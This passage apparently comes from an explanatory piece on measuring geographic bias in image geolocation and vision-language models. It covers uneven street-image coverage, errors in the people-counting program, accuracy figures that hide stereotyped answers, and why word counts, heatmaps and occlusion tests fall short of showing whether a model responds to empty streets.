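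Street images can cover all of a city's roads and still show some neighbourhoods far more often than others. Alpherts, Ghebreab and Van Noord (2025), in *Artifacts of Idiosyncracy in Global Street View Data*, compared the number of pictures with the road network in 28 cities. Street View covers all of Los Angeles, but has far more pictures of some neighbourhoods than others. In Dakar, almost all the pictures on Mapillary, where anyone can upload pictures, come from the western part of the city. Researchers should therefore sample streets at random within each type of neighbourhood and match the hour and season, instead of counting every available picture.

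The counting program makes mistakes too. The one Ghodgaonkar and colleagues used had an F1 score of 0.71 on their camera images and mistook road dividers and figures on a banner for people. If such mistakes are more common in one country's pictures, perhaps because of cheaper cameras, they will distort the comparison. Researchers should check a sample of pictures from every country by hand.

The counted pictures also have to resemble the test pictures, because tourists tend to photograph busy squares, while Street View cars also record back streets.

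### What accuracy, word counts and attention maps miss

A model's answers can move towards X without changing its accuracy. In the example, the 16 additional answers of X might all replace other wrong answers, leaving the number of correct answers unchanged. Malik and Johansson (2023), in *Controlling for Stereotypes in Multimodal Language Model Evaluation*, showed how much we can miss by looking only at a single accuracy figure. They asked two older models for the colour of objects in photographs. With typical colours, such as a yellow banana, LXMERT was right 72 percent of the time and FLAVA 74 percent. With unusual colours, such as a green banana, FLAVA's accuracy fell only to 69 percent, but LXMERT's fell to 11 percent because it had mostly been giving the usual colour regardless of the picture.

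Counting the words in explanations doesn't show whether the objects mentioned affected the guess. In the explanations that Mukherjee and colleagues analysed, "cars" was among the characteristic words for Australia, Brazil and Canada, but removing the cars might not change any of those guesses. For eight open models, *Counterfactual Tests* compared how much removing an object changed the answer with whether the explanation mentioned that object. On one set of questions, the correlation averaged 0.30 when the model answered first and 0.20 when it explained first. Explanations sometimes left out objects whose removal had a large effect.

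Attention maps and similar heatmaps are poor at showing whether a model is responding to emptiness, because they can only highlight what is in the picture. In *GeoBiaset*, heatmaps for GeoCLIP put more weight on the inserted person when the scene had no landmark. A deserted street has no person to highlight, and a bright patch on the road could mean that the model is responding to the lack of traffic, the type of asphalt or the lane markings.

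Covering the parts of an image that a heatmap highlights can test whether they affect a model's guess. Durrieu, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models*, trained a network to tell France, India and Japan apart, then covered the objects that heatmaps had marked as important. Accuracy fell more than when they covered random areas of similar size. This shows that the highlighted areas mattered, but not what the network would guess from an empty street, because covering a car leaves a blank patch rather than visible road.

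Emptying the street in an image tests whether emptiness itself affects the model's guess. If the guess doesn't change, the model may ignore emptiness, or it may use it only when other clues are weak, in which case a distinctive building could keep the guess the same. Researchers could sort the scenes by the model's confidence in its original guess and check whether emptying the street changes the least confident guesses.
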